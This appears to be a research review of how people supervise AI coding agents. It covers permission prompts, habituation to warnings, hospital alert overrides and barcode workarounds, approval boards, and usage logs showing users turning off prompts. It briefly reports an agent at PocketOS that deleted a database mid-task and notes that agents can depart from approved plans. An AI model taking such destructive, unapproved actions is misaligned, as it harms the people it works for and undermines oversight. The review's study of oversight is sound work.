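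Not all seven actions in Yan's experiment were harmful. Of the participants who were asked about every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

People may also supervise an agent well without understanding much of what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent operate web pages that contained manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation than people working alone. They often avoided it by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, which is safe but leaves a lot of work unfinished. They noticed fewer of the manipulative designs than people working alone did, because they were following the agent and not the page.

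### Signing off finished work

A reviewer who signs off code before release has more time and more to read than someone answering a permission prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent returned correct code, code that visibly failed the automated checks, or code that passed them despite a hidden defect. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

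The programmers failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they are unsure. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners 17%, though these percentages are rough because the groups were so small. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

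Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect after finding it, so requiring every reviewer to take 11 minutes wouldn't necessarily help them catch more defects.

The programmers caught 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second. Between the halves, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first solutions had actually performed. Practice may explain some of the gain, but this feedback is also a plausible cause, and most reviewers at work never get any. A firm that plants errors to measure its catch rate could use the same errors to give its reviewers feedback.

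### Rare dangers are easier to miss

The experiments on permission prompts disagree widely about how good people are:

| Experiment | How common bad requests were | Share that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plainest prompt | Half of all requests | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | About a third | About two-thirds |

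Anthropic's result is far below the others, possibly because its experiment is the only one in which danger was rare. In visual search experiments modeled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one.

The experiments also differ in their participants, their tasks and what they count as bad, so the comparison isn't clean. A better test would show similar people the same prompts and vary only how many were dangerous. But no firm would keep an agent that misbehaved in a third of its requests. Anthropic's experiment is the closest to real work in how rarely dangerous requests appear, and it may even overstate how well reviewers do, since a developer could go for months without seeing a dangerous command. It is safer to assume that a busy developer answering permission prompts will catch closer to 14% of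 dangerous requests than 60%.

### How people learn to ignore warnings

Anthropic's testers may have been inattentive from the start because they had already spent years dismissing pop-ups. People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain scans to show that activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply on only the second exposure to a security warning, and fell further after that.

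Brain activity may weaken because a familiar image takes less effort to process, even if people still obey the warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) tested behavior directly. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded phone apps each weekday from a store that the researchers had secretly built. The instructions listed four permissions that no app should have, including the power to delete photos or charge a credit card. Students had to pass a quiz on the list, and they knew they could lose course credit for approving too many dangerous apps.

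At the start, the students turned down 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, those who always saw the same warning design turned down 55%, while those whose warning kept changing its appearance turned down 76%.

These students knew the rule and had something to lose by breaking it. They also saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, which a developer using an agent in manual mode can exceed in a few minutes. People can therefore become habituated even when approvals are infrequent. It is encouraging that the students did well at first, since this suggests people can be good at refusing something when they have just learned exactly what to refuse, though Anthropic's testers had no such list.

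Students were also more likely to heed a warning after a break of at least a day, which supports the suggestion in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that firms rotate people through reviewing duties. But Vance et al. also ran a five-day eye-tracking experiment and found that attention recovered less on each successive night, so a night's rest probably doesn't fully restore a reviewer's attention.

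Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* (2025) reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to everyday notifications also paid less attention to security warnings they had never seen before. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from ordinary notifications or required a different action to dismiss. If the same happens with approvals, people who are used to other notifications may pay little attention to approval requests, even when a firm makes those requests rare.

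None of this research followed developers through months of work with agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study, still lists as a hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. Anthropic's experiment supports this hypothesis over a single session, and the research on warnings makes it likely to hold over longer periods.

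### What a better warning can do

Some warnings work well. Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million browser warnings in May and June 2013. Between 9% and 23% of people clicked through warnings about malicious software or fraudulent websites. When the browser couldn't verify a website's identity, 33% of Firefox users and 70.2% of Chrome users continued anyway.

Warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites were almost always right, whereas identity warnings often resulted from a harmless mistake by the website's owner. People may have learned which warnings to believe. If so, they could also learn to ignore permission prompts, since nearly all of them concern safe commands. But false alarms can't easily explain why Chrome users ignored the identity warning twice as often as Firefox users.

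Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, tested whether the warning's design explained why Chrome users continued past it more often than Firefox users did. They showed a copy of Firefox's warning to randomly chosen Chrome users, and 56.1% continued, compared with 67.9% of those who saw Chrome's own warning. They estimated that adding Firefox's final confirmation box might have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design would then explain between a third and a half of the gap between the browsers.

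Many design changes made little difference. Adding a picture of a policeman had no useful effect. Requiring an extra click didn't help either, because 98% of people who clicked the first button also clicked the second. Firefox's confirmation box, which gave more technical detail, stopped 15% of the people who reached it.

The extra click is the most similar of these to a common response to agent errors, which is to add another confirmation. If the second confirmation adds no information, people will probably approve it for the same reason they approved the first. Hossain and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their volunteers became more careful when a single prompt included more information.

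### A drug alert that doctors could hardly avoid

A firm that no longer trusts prompts might instead require an approval that nobody can click past. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial of this approach that they and colleagues ran at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

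Normally, a pharmacist phoned any doctor or nurse practitioner who ordered the two drugs together. The trial assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to that system or to a new alert that blocked the order. To order both drugs anyway, a clinician who got the alert had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia.

Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 blocked orders (57.2%). In the comparison group, the figure was 20 of 148 (13.5%). The alert was most effective in its first three months and then gradually became less so, but the two groups still differed at the end.

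The researchers also checked every month for patients who had missed treatment because of the alert, and found four. Two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. A third waited three days for the antibiotic, and the fourth, who was critically ill, didn't receive it as a preventive treatment. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four came to harm. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial after six months. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

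If the alert raised the desired response from 13.5% to 57.2%, it changed about 85 of the 194 orders and disrupted the treatment of four patients. The trial didn't measure how many bleeds those changes prevented, and some of the 85 patients may have needed both drugs. Strom and Schinnar conclude that it isn't clear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

The trial is good evidence that a strict approval requirement can change behavior when a phone call from a colleague does not. But the alert sometimes stopped the right treatment, even though the researchers had chosen a single combination of drugs with a well-established danger. A firm that applied a similar block to every change an agent makes to a live system would also stop some urgent repairs. For example, if the bookings page goes down at 3 a.m. and the agent's fix has to wait for a database engineer to wake up, the approval requirement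 lengthens the outage.

The Philadelphia researchers found these delays by searching patients' records. A firm that counts only the bad changes it blocked would miss such delays and see a success. One trial also can't show how strict alerts perform in general, and much of the other research on prescribing alerts is weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that most studies fell short of its quality criteria. Only 2 of the 13 randomized trials concealed from recruiters which group the next participant would join.

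### After people see a machine err

Individuals readily approve an agent's actions, yet firms can react strongly when one of those actions goes wrong. Algorithm aversion may help explain the contrast. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described it in five experiments in 2015. Participants chose whether a person or a statistical model would make forecasts for them, and they earned more if the forecasts were accurate. Those who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't watched it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

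In 2018 the same researchers reduced the aversion by letting participants adjust an imperfect model's forecasts, which made them much more willing to use it. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control but didn't need very much.

Requiring approval gives a nervous manager some control, which may restore confidence in an agent without making the agent safer. For example, all three groups of Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control, even though one group let through far more unwanted actions. The confidence still has some value if the manager would otherwise ban a useful agent. But a manager's feeling of control is poor evidence that the approvals stop unwanted actions.

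Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in 2019 that people often give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm than from another person. Their participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, so this doesn't contradict the 2015 result. Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol found in 2017 that after receiving bad advice, people reduced their reliance on a computer's advice more than on a human's. Later research gives more support for a reaction to visible errors than for a general dislike of algorithms.

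An individual reviewer's caution after an agent's error may be short-lived. When a hidden defect came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 12 of 24. When one task that the agent did correctly came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Drug firms' caution also fades after a serious error, but over a much longer period.

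The forecasting experiments are weak evidence about how managers at a software company would respond to an agent's error. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were wrong to reject the model, because its forecasts were more accurate. A firm whose agent has just deleted a database usually doesn't know whether the agent is safer than its engineers, and may be right to become more cautious. Algorithm aversion also predicts that people will treat machines more harshly than other people, but Amazon's reported two-reviewer rule covered both. A direct test would give managers identical reports of an outage, except that half would blame an agent and half an engineer, and compare how many approvals the managers asked for in each case.

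## Field studies of older approval systems in hospitals and software teams

Most experiments on approval last a few hours or weeks, but doctors, nurses and software engineers have worked under warnings and sign-off rules for decades, with real patients and live systems at stake. Their records show how people respond to checks they face every day, but rarely explain the reasons for those responses.

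### Drug alerts and overrides

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and interrupts with an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert by dismissing it and continuing. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range, 46.2% to 96.2%, across 23 studies. The two reviews may share some early studies, but three of the newer studies in the 2020 review, with data from 2016 and 2017, still report rates of 66% to 93%.

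An override is often the right decision, so these figures don't prove that doctors have stopped reading the alerts. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years, or may plan to order extra blood tests. Poly and colleagues list "will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before" as the most common reasons doctors give. Experts who reviewed patients' charts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

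The override rate is a poor measure of how well doctors respond to alerts. In two extreme cases, the doctors who overrode a larger share of alerts made better decisions. EHRIntelligence describes a study in which doctors overrode all 37,100 alerts that advised changing a dose. The researchers judged 90.5% of those overrides appropriate, because most of the alerts were wrong. Poly and colleagues cite a study of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, in which doctors overrode 78.2% of the alerts, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate.

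The same caution applies to AI agents. A developer who approves 99% of an agent's commands may be clicking without reading, or may be correctly rejecting the one command in a hundred that is dangerous. A catch rate can distinguish these cases, but the approval rate is the same in both.

Only five of the 23 studies looked at injuries from drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more injuries. In the study with the 100% override rate, four of the five drug injuries found came after an inappropriate override.

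One way to find bad overrides is to have someone else review them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* covers a teaching hospital whose system generated 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions from 2019 to 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of the alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of the ones they reviewed, and doctors accepted 79.2% of the recommendations. That makes about 25 changed prescriptions for every 1,000 overrides reviewed. This yield is low, but the pharmacists were checking decisions that doctors had already made despite a severe warning, and their training was different from the doctors'.

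Each alert takes little time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large American health system where staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or roughly five seconds each. That is long enough to dismiss an alert and lose one's train of thought, but probably too short to reconsider a prescription.

### Why people accept fewer alerts as they get more

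Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too many alerts and too little time to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitized, responding less to an alert each time they see it. The researchers used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centers in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The records included nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug alerts.

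Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder was associated with a 30% relative drop in acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within a year, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% relative drop in acceptance.

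Workload had no detectable effect on how many reminders clinicians accepted, whether it was measured by patients seen or visits per year. But a full-time doctor who works at a steady pace and a part-time doctor who rushes through two days a week can have the same annual totals, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of time pressure.

Ignoring reminders may also cause some of the repetition, as well as result from it, because a clinician who ignores a reminder to order a blood test will probably see it again at the next visit. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient. Some of them had presumably already made up their minds and learned nothing new from the repeated reminders.

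The evidence on desensitization is mixed. Of the six newly introduced reminders with enough data to follow over time, only one lost its effect after an early peak. It was for flu shots, which many patients had already received elsewhere by late in the season. But Ancker and colleagues cite a study of alerts asking doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, in which the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The three-week experiment with phone apps also found a decline, and six reminders are too few to overturn those results.

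A firm that uses agents would need a different fix under each explanation. Changing an alert's appearance should help if people tire of it because it looks familiar. If they tire of it because it is usually irrelevant, the firm should ask for approval less often, for instance by not asking again about a harmless command that a developer has already approved in the same project.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

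Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston provides an unusually good test of asking less often, because it first increased its alerts and then reduced them. In May 2015, the hospital replaced its own prescribing software, which had a short, carefully chosen list of dangerous drug combinations, with a commercial system that had a much longer list (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018, *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*). Interruptive alerts about drug interactions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and the share that doctors accepted fell from 30.7% to 6.2%.

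In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and acceptance of the medium ones rose from 6.9% to 9.2%. The change therefore helped, but it reversed only a small part of the earlier fall in acceptance.

One reason may be that doctors still received many other alerts, such as those about allergies and doses. The total number of alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors may also have stopped trusting the system by then. Wright and colleagues put more weight on how the new software presented its alerts. The old software warned doctors as soon as they chose a drug and required a reason for overriding a medium-severity alert. It blocked the most dangerous combinations, as the hard-stop alert in the Philadelphia trial did. The new software waited until the doctor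 was ready to sign, showed all the alerts together, and let the doctor dismiss them with one click. Acceptance fell even for alerts about the same pair of drugs, the antibiotic ciprofloxacin and the blood thinner warfarin, from 31.7% to 17.9%.

A coding agent that works for an hour and then asks its user to approve everything at once puts that user in a similar position, because refusing means throwing away work.

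Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore removed its intermediate-severity drug interaction alerts in January 2014. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), the share of orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Acceptance of alerts about duplicate drugs stayed at 7.7%, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly, although the hospital had hoped that doctors would pay more attention to other kinds of alert after the change.

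The improvement in Baltimore may not reflect better attention. The researchers couldn't separate severe from intermediate interaction alerts in the earlier period, so the acceptance rate might have risen simply because the hospital had removed the alerts that doctors accepted least. The number of accepted alerts fell even as the rate rose. Among orders that set off a single alert, doctors accepted 398 interaction alerts in the five months before the change and 175 in the five months after. The 223 cancellations that no longer happened might have protected some patients and deprived others of a useful drug.

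Neither study measured harm to patients, the outcome that should decide whether to keep an alert. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) does mention it. A Japanese university hospital removed two alerts that had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month. One marked a drug as "powerful", and the other warned that the hospital would be paid less for prescribing seven or more drugs together. Prescriptions of powerful drugs didn't increase afterward, but the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point. The researchers observed no harm to patients in connection with the change.

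That is weak evidence of safety, because the article doesn't explain how the researchers looked for harm, and the hospital had chosen to remove alerts that seemed to matter little for safety. The researchers also didn't measure whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully. In the accompanying survey, 55% of doctors said they sometimes dismissed alerts without reading them, but 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a critical safety event. The doctors' answers suggest that some alerts were worth keeping, which is a good reason to remove alerts selectively.

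*Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that in all the hospitals it studied, doctors had asked for every alert to be turned off, not just selected ones. Their request resembles developers' choice of bypass mode, except that the doctors asked the hospital to make the change.

### How nurses got around the barcode scanner

Nurses found ways around a barcode check without turning it off. Many hospitals require a nurse to scan a barcode on the medicine and another on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. If they don't match, the system warns the nurse. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied this process at five American hospitals from 2003 to 2006 by watching nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings and analyzing the systems' logs (*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, 2008).

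They found 15 types of workaround, which fell into three groups:

- Seven left out a step, such as giving a drug without scanning the patient.
- One changed the order, with nurses recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it.
- Seven added or altered a step, such as muting the alarm or scanning a copy of the patient's barcode from somewhere else.

Researchers saw those copies on doorframes, carts and supply cupboards, and on rings that nurses wore on their belts. Some hospitals also required a second nurse to confirm high-risk drugs, and that nurse sometimes did so without looking.

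Koppel and colleagues identified 31 causes, most of which had little to do with laziness. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some computer carts were too big to fit into patients' rooms. Staff sometimes covered a medicine's barcode with a label reminding nurses to scan it. Nurses also had to decide whether to wake a sleeping patient to scan a wristband, and those who let the patient sleep may well have been right.

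In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients. These figures exclude workarounds, and nobody knows how common those were, because a nurse who scans a spare barcode on a doorframe leaves a record that looks like perfect compliance. For 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, nurses recorded only that the barcode wouldn't scan. They attributed just 35 to a procedure that was slower or harder than the alternatives. They had good reason to avoid that explanation, since it amounts to admitting a shortcut, but it would be surprising if they had invented most of the scanning failures.

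The scanners still prevented mistakes. Over a later year, 23,828 alerts, or nearly four per thousand scans, apparently led nurses to change the drug or find the right patient. Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the workarounds caused, so the net effect on patients can't be determined from their study.

The problem persisted as the technology matured. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarizes a study of two wards at a Norwegian hospital, where researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medications. The nurses didn't follow the barcode policy in more than half of the observations, even with a researcher in the room.

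Koppel and colleagues recommend making a policy easier to follow than to work around, and doubt that repeating the rules or adding more would help. For a firm whose developers pre-answer permission prompts, that means finding out which prompts get in the way, and why, before disciplining anyone. Some developers may be careless, but others may have an approval button that times out while they are reading.

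### Approval boards in software companies

Many software companies send important changes for approval to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research program that is now part of Google, surveys software professionals about such practices. In DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose employers required approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be on low-performing teams. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

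DORA's *Streamlining change approval* suggests why boards might achieve so little. People far from the work may not understand what a change will do, and a board that treats every change alike has less time for the dangerous ones. Approval can also make each release riskier. If a board meets once a week, a team will save up its changes and release them together. When 20 changes go live at once and the checkout page breaks, engineers have 20 possible causes to check instead of one. The 2019 survey supported the idea that more approvals lead to slower and larger releases.

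DORA concludes that firms make things worse when they respond to outages with heavier approvals. This conclusion rests on correlations between answers that people gave about their own teams, so the survey can't show that the approvals caused the harm.

Teams that fail often are probably more likely to be given approval requirements, since the first link in the chain is that errors lead to approvals. Suppose a team breaks its live system every month until its managers send every change to a board, after which it breaks the system every other month. The board has halved the failures, but a survey would still show a team with a board failing more often than teams without one. If boards tend to appear where failures are common, finding no difference in failure rates could mean that the boards work.

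The figure of 2.6 also partly reflects how DORA classifies teams, which depends in part on how often they release software and how quickly a change goes live. A board that delays every change by a week pushes a team toward the low-performing group even if it has no other effect. The figure is therefore better evidence that boards slow delivery, the second link, than that they make software less reliable.

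One sentence in the 2019 report says earlier research found that heavy approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would ordinarily mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. The rest of the report contradicts that reading, as does the 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. As quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the book reports no correlation between outside approval and the share of changes that fail. It also calls such approval worse than no approval at all, which is a stronger claim than a survey can support.

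DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review every change before it joins the main code, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. Amazon's reported two-reviewer rule is closer to this than to approval by an outside board, so the 2019 results are weak evidence against it. A clear approval process also helps. Respondents who understood how to get a change approved, and were confident of getting it through in good time, were 1.8 times more likely to be on the best-performing teams. A firm could quickly improve how it explains its process without removing any approval steps.

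### Code review as AI writes more of the code

DORA's later surveys cover teams that use AI, most of which still rely on colleagues to review code. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025), in *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and concluded that AI magnifies the strengths of good organizations and the problems of bad ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI helps teams release more but often makes their software less stable. The year before, DORA had found that AI slowed delivery, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. Teams seem to have improved more at moving AI-written code through their process than at catching its faults.

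Baolin and Harvey report in *Balancing AI tensions* that some of the time engineers save by writing code with AI goes into checking it. Their evidence is interviews and other accounts by engineers at large companies. According to Kodus' *The ROI of AI in Software Development Runs Through Code Review*, DORA's 2026 report, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development*, therefore covers the whole path from code to release and when AI pays off for the business. Kodus sells code-review software, which may explain its emphasis on the review stage.

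Companies that sell engineering analytics have the largest collections of data on review queues. They track pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting review. *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks* (baeseokjae, 2026) summarizes LinearB's data on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organizations in 2025, in which AI-generated ones took 5.3 times longer in review. *Code Review Is Now the Bottleneck* (code-board) reports that Opsera, using data on more than 250,000 developers, found that AI-generated pull requests waited 4.6 times longer. Both companies sell products to people who worry about slow engineering, but their separate datasets both show longer delays for AI-generated pull requests.

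A shortage of reviewers can't fully explain these gaps. If reviewers took all pull requests in the order they arrived, the AI-generated ones would wait about as long as the rest, however many there were. Reviewers may be putting them off, perhaps because they are long or less urgent, or because nobody on the team can explain them. If a firm hired more reviewers, they might also review their colleagues' code first.

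In Plandek's *2026 Engineering Productivity Benchmarks*, the slowest quarter of teams using AI took more than 35 hours on average to merge a pull request, while the best took under 21. These figures don't show whether anyone read the code before it was merged, and merging quickly is only good if someone did. Bowley's *Findings from DX’s 2025 report* lists review alongside meetings, interruptions and slow automated builds as delays that together take more of developers' time than AI saves.

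### What carries over to agents

The finding that people respond less as requests multiply probably applies to agents too, and agents can produce requests much faster than hospital software does. The clinicians in New York typically received about 5,000 reminders and drug alerts a year. A practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues of one click every ten seconds, and at that rate a developer would reach 5,000 in about 14 hours. Drug alerts appear only when the software has found a possible danger, whereas many permission prompts appear simply because an agent is trying to run a command. If doctors ignore alerts because most are irrelevant, developers have even more reason to ignore prompts.

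Hospitals have more time to catch a bad decision than firms that use AI agents. After a doctor overrides an alert, a pharmacist may question the order, and a nurse still has to scan the drug at the bedside. An agent's command usually takes effect as soon as the user approves it. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Reviewing overrides afterward, as the pharmacists did, would work for agents only if the firm delayed the action or could reverse it.

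Many agent actions are easier to reverse than a dose of the wrong drug. A firm can keep old versions of files and restore a database from a backup that the agent can't reach. It can then drop approvals for changes to either at much less risk than a hospital takes when it drops an alert. The case for a human check is stronger for payments, emails to customers and leaked records, which are harder to reverse.

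The comparison with approvals of AI agents' commands is weakest on the reviewer's expertise. A doctor who overrides an alert often has information the software lacks, such as how the patient reacted last time, while a person who approves an agent's command may have less information about it than the agent that wrote it. The high share of appropriate overrides in some hospitals therefore doesn't justify trusting quick approvals of agents' commands. An engineer reviewing a colleague's code is more like the doctor, if the engineer knows the system and the colleague can explain the change.

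Doctors and nurses also had fewer alternatives to the approved system than developers do. A nurse could get around the scanner by scanning a barcode on a doorframe but couldn't easily get drugs from outside the hospital, while a developer can quickly install an unapproved agent. The hospital studies therefore make it more plausible that people will turn off or fake the checks inside an approved tool, but they don't test whether people will switch to a different tool.

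## Usage records: how people approve agents' actions in practice

Companies that sell coding agents keep logs similar to the hospitals' records of overridden alerts. The logs show how often users approve a command, refuse it or turn off approval prompts, but not whether users read the prompts.

### Commands and plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The share of refusals more than halved. Fatigue, better models or an influx of new users could each explain the drop.

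Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. They probably do, but an approval rate can't prove it, just as override rates couldn't prove it for doctors. If much less than 3% of commands are dangerous, most refusals must have other causes, such as a harmless command that isn't what the user wanted. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions is much better evidence of inattention.

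Claude Code can also present a plan of what it intends to do before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Suppose a developer asks for a faster bookings page, and the agent proposes to rewrite a query and restructure the bookings table. The developer knows whether the table is off-limits and can refuse for that reason without reading any code. The developer also decides only once, before the agent has done anything, so refusing takes little more than a sentence of explanation. A permission prompt shows a line of code in the middle of the job, and refusing it holds up the work. It makes sense that people would scrutinize a few large decisions more than many small ones, and the gap between the two rejection rates is wide enough to take seriously.

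Scrutiny can't account for all of that gap. Plans are probably wrong more often than commands are, and rejecting a plan may just mean asking for a revision. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, which surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asked why they step in while an agent is working. Of those who answered, 65% chose a misunderstood task or a wrong direction, and 34% chose a risky or destructive command. People who ask for plans may also be more careful to begin with.

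Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee what the agent will do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. The agent at PocketOS resorted to deletion partway through a routine task, so a plan probably wouldn't have included that step.

Prompts may still produce more refusals in total. At these rates, a user who reviews one plan and answers 50 prompts in a session would refuse an average of 1.5 commands and 0.4 plans. But the user would answer about 33 prompts for each command refused, and review fewer than three plans for each plan refused.

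### Turning the prompts off

Anthropic also counted several ways of avoiding approval prompts for shell commands (instructions to the computer's command line), but the figures measure quite different things.

| What Anthropic counted | Share | What the figure may include |
|---|---|---|
| Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | People who did it once, months earlier |
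| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | Narrow rules for harmless commands |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | Sessions inside isolated containers |

Only the last figure measures how people routinely work. The 62% includes both people who tried bypass mode for an afternoon and people who never turn it off.

The rules in the second row can matter as much as bypass mode. According to Anthropic, 5% of users have rules that allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow anything run through an interpreter, a program that executes code in a language such as Python. A developer might write the second kind of rule to avoid approving each test run, but a Python program can also delete files or send them somewhere, so the rule permits almost everything. The announcement doesn't make clear whether these are percentages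 of all active command-line users or only of those with rules. If they are percentages of all active users, about 48% of active users had largely disabled their prompts; otherwise, about 24% had. In June, the share of users with rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

OpenAI noticed the same habit in internal use of its coding agent, Codex, where "a sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". It also describes users who switch to Full Access mode, which removes all restrictions, and attributes both habits to frustration with approval requests. Reports from two competitors are stronger evidence than a report from one, but each company was promoting an automated reviewer as the remedy, and OpenAI gives no percentage.

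A developer who has approved the same test command a hundred times loses little by no longer being asked about it. But the convenient rule lets the agent run any Python code without asking, when the developer has only learned that one test is safe.

These figures predate mid-August 2026, when auto mode became the default on most of Anthropic's plans, so current shares are probably quite different. Auto mode also suspends the broadest rules while it is on, because they would let commands skip the automated check.

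### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, where a turn is the work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

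Anthropic concludes that experienced users switch from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. If so, they give up less oversight than the drop in approvals suggests.

Both trends also have more ordinary explanations. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Users who see approval prompts can stop the agent by refusing one, but users without prompts have to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if nobody was watching more closely.

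If interruption is to replace approval as a safety check, people's reasons for interrupting matter too. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic doesn't list preventing damage among the common reasons, though some corrections presumably prevented it. An interruption also has to come in time. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

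The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. We can't say whether that is too many without knowing how many of those turns should have been interrupted.

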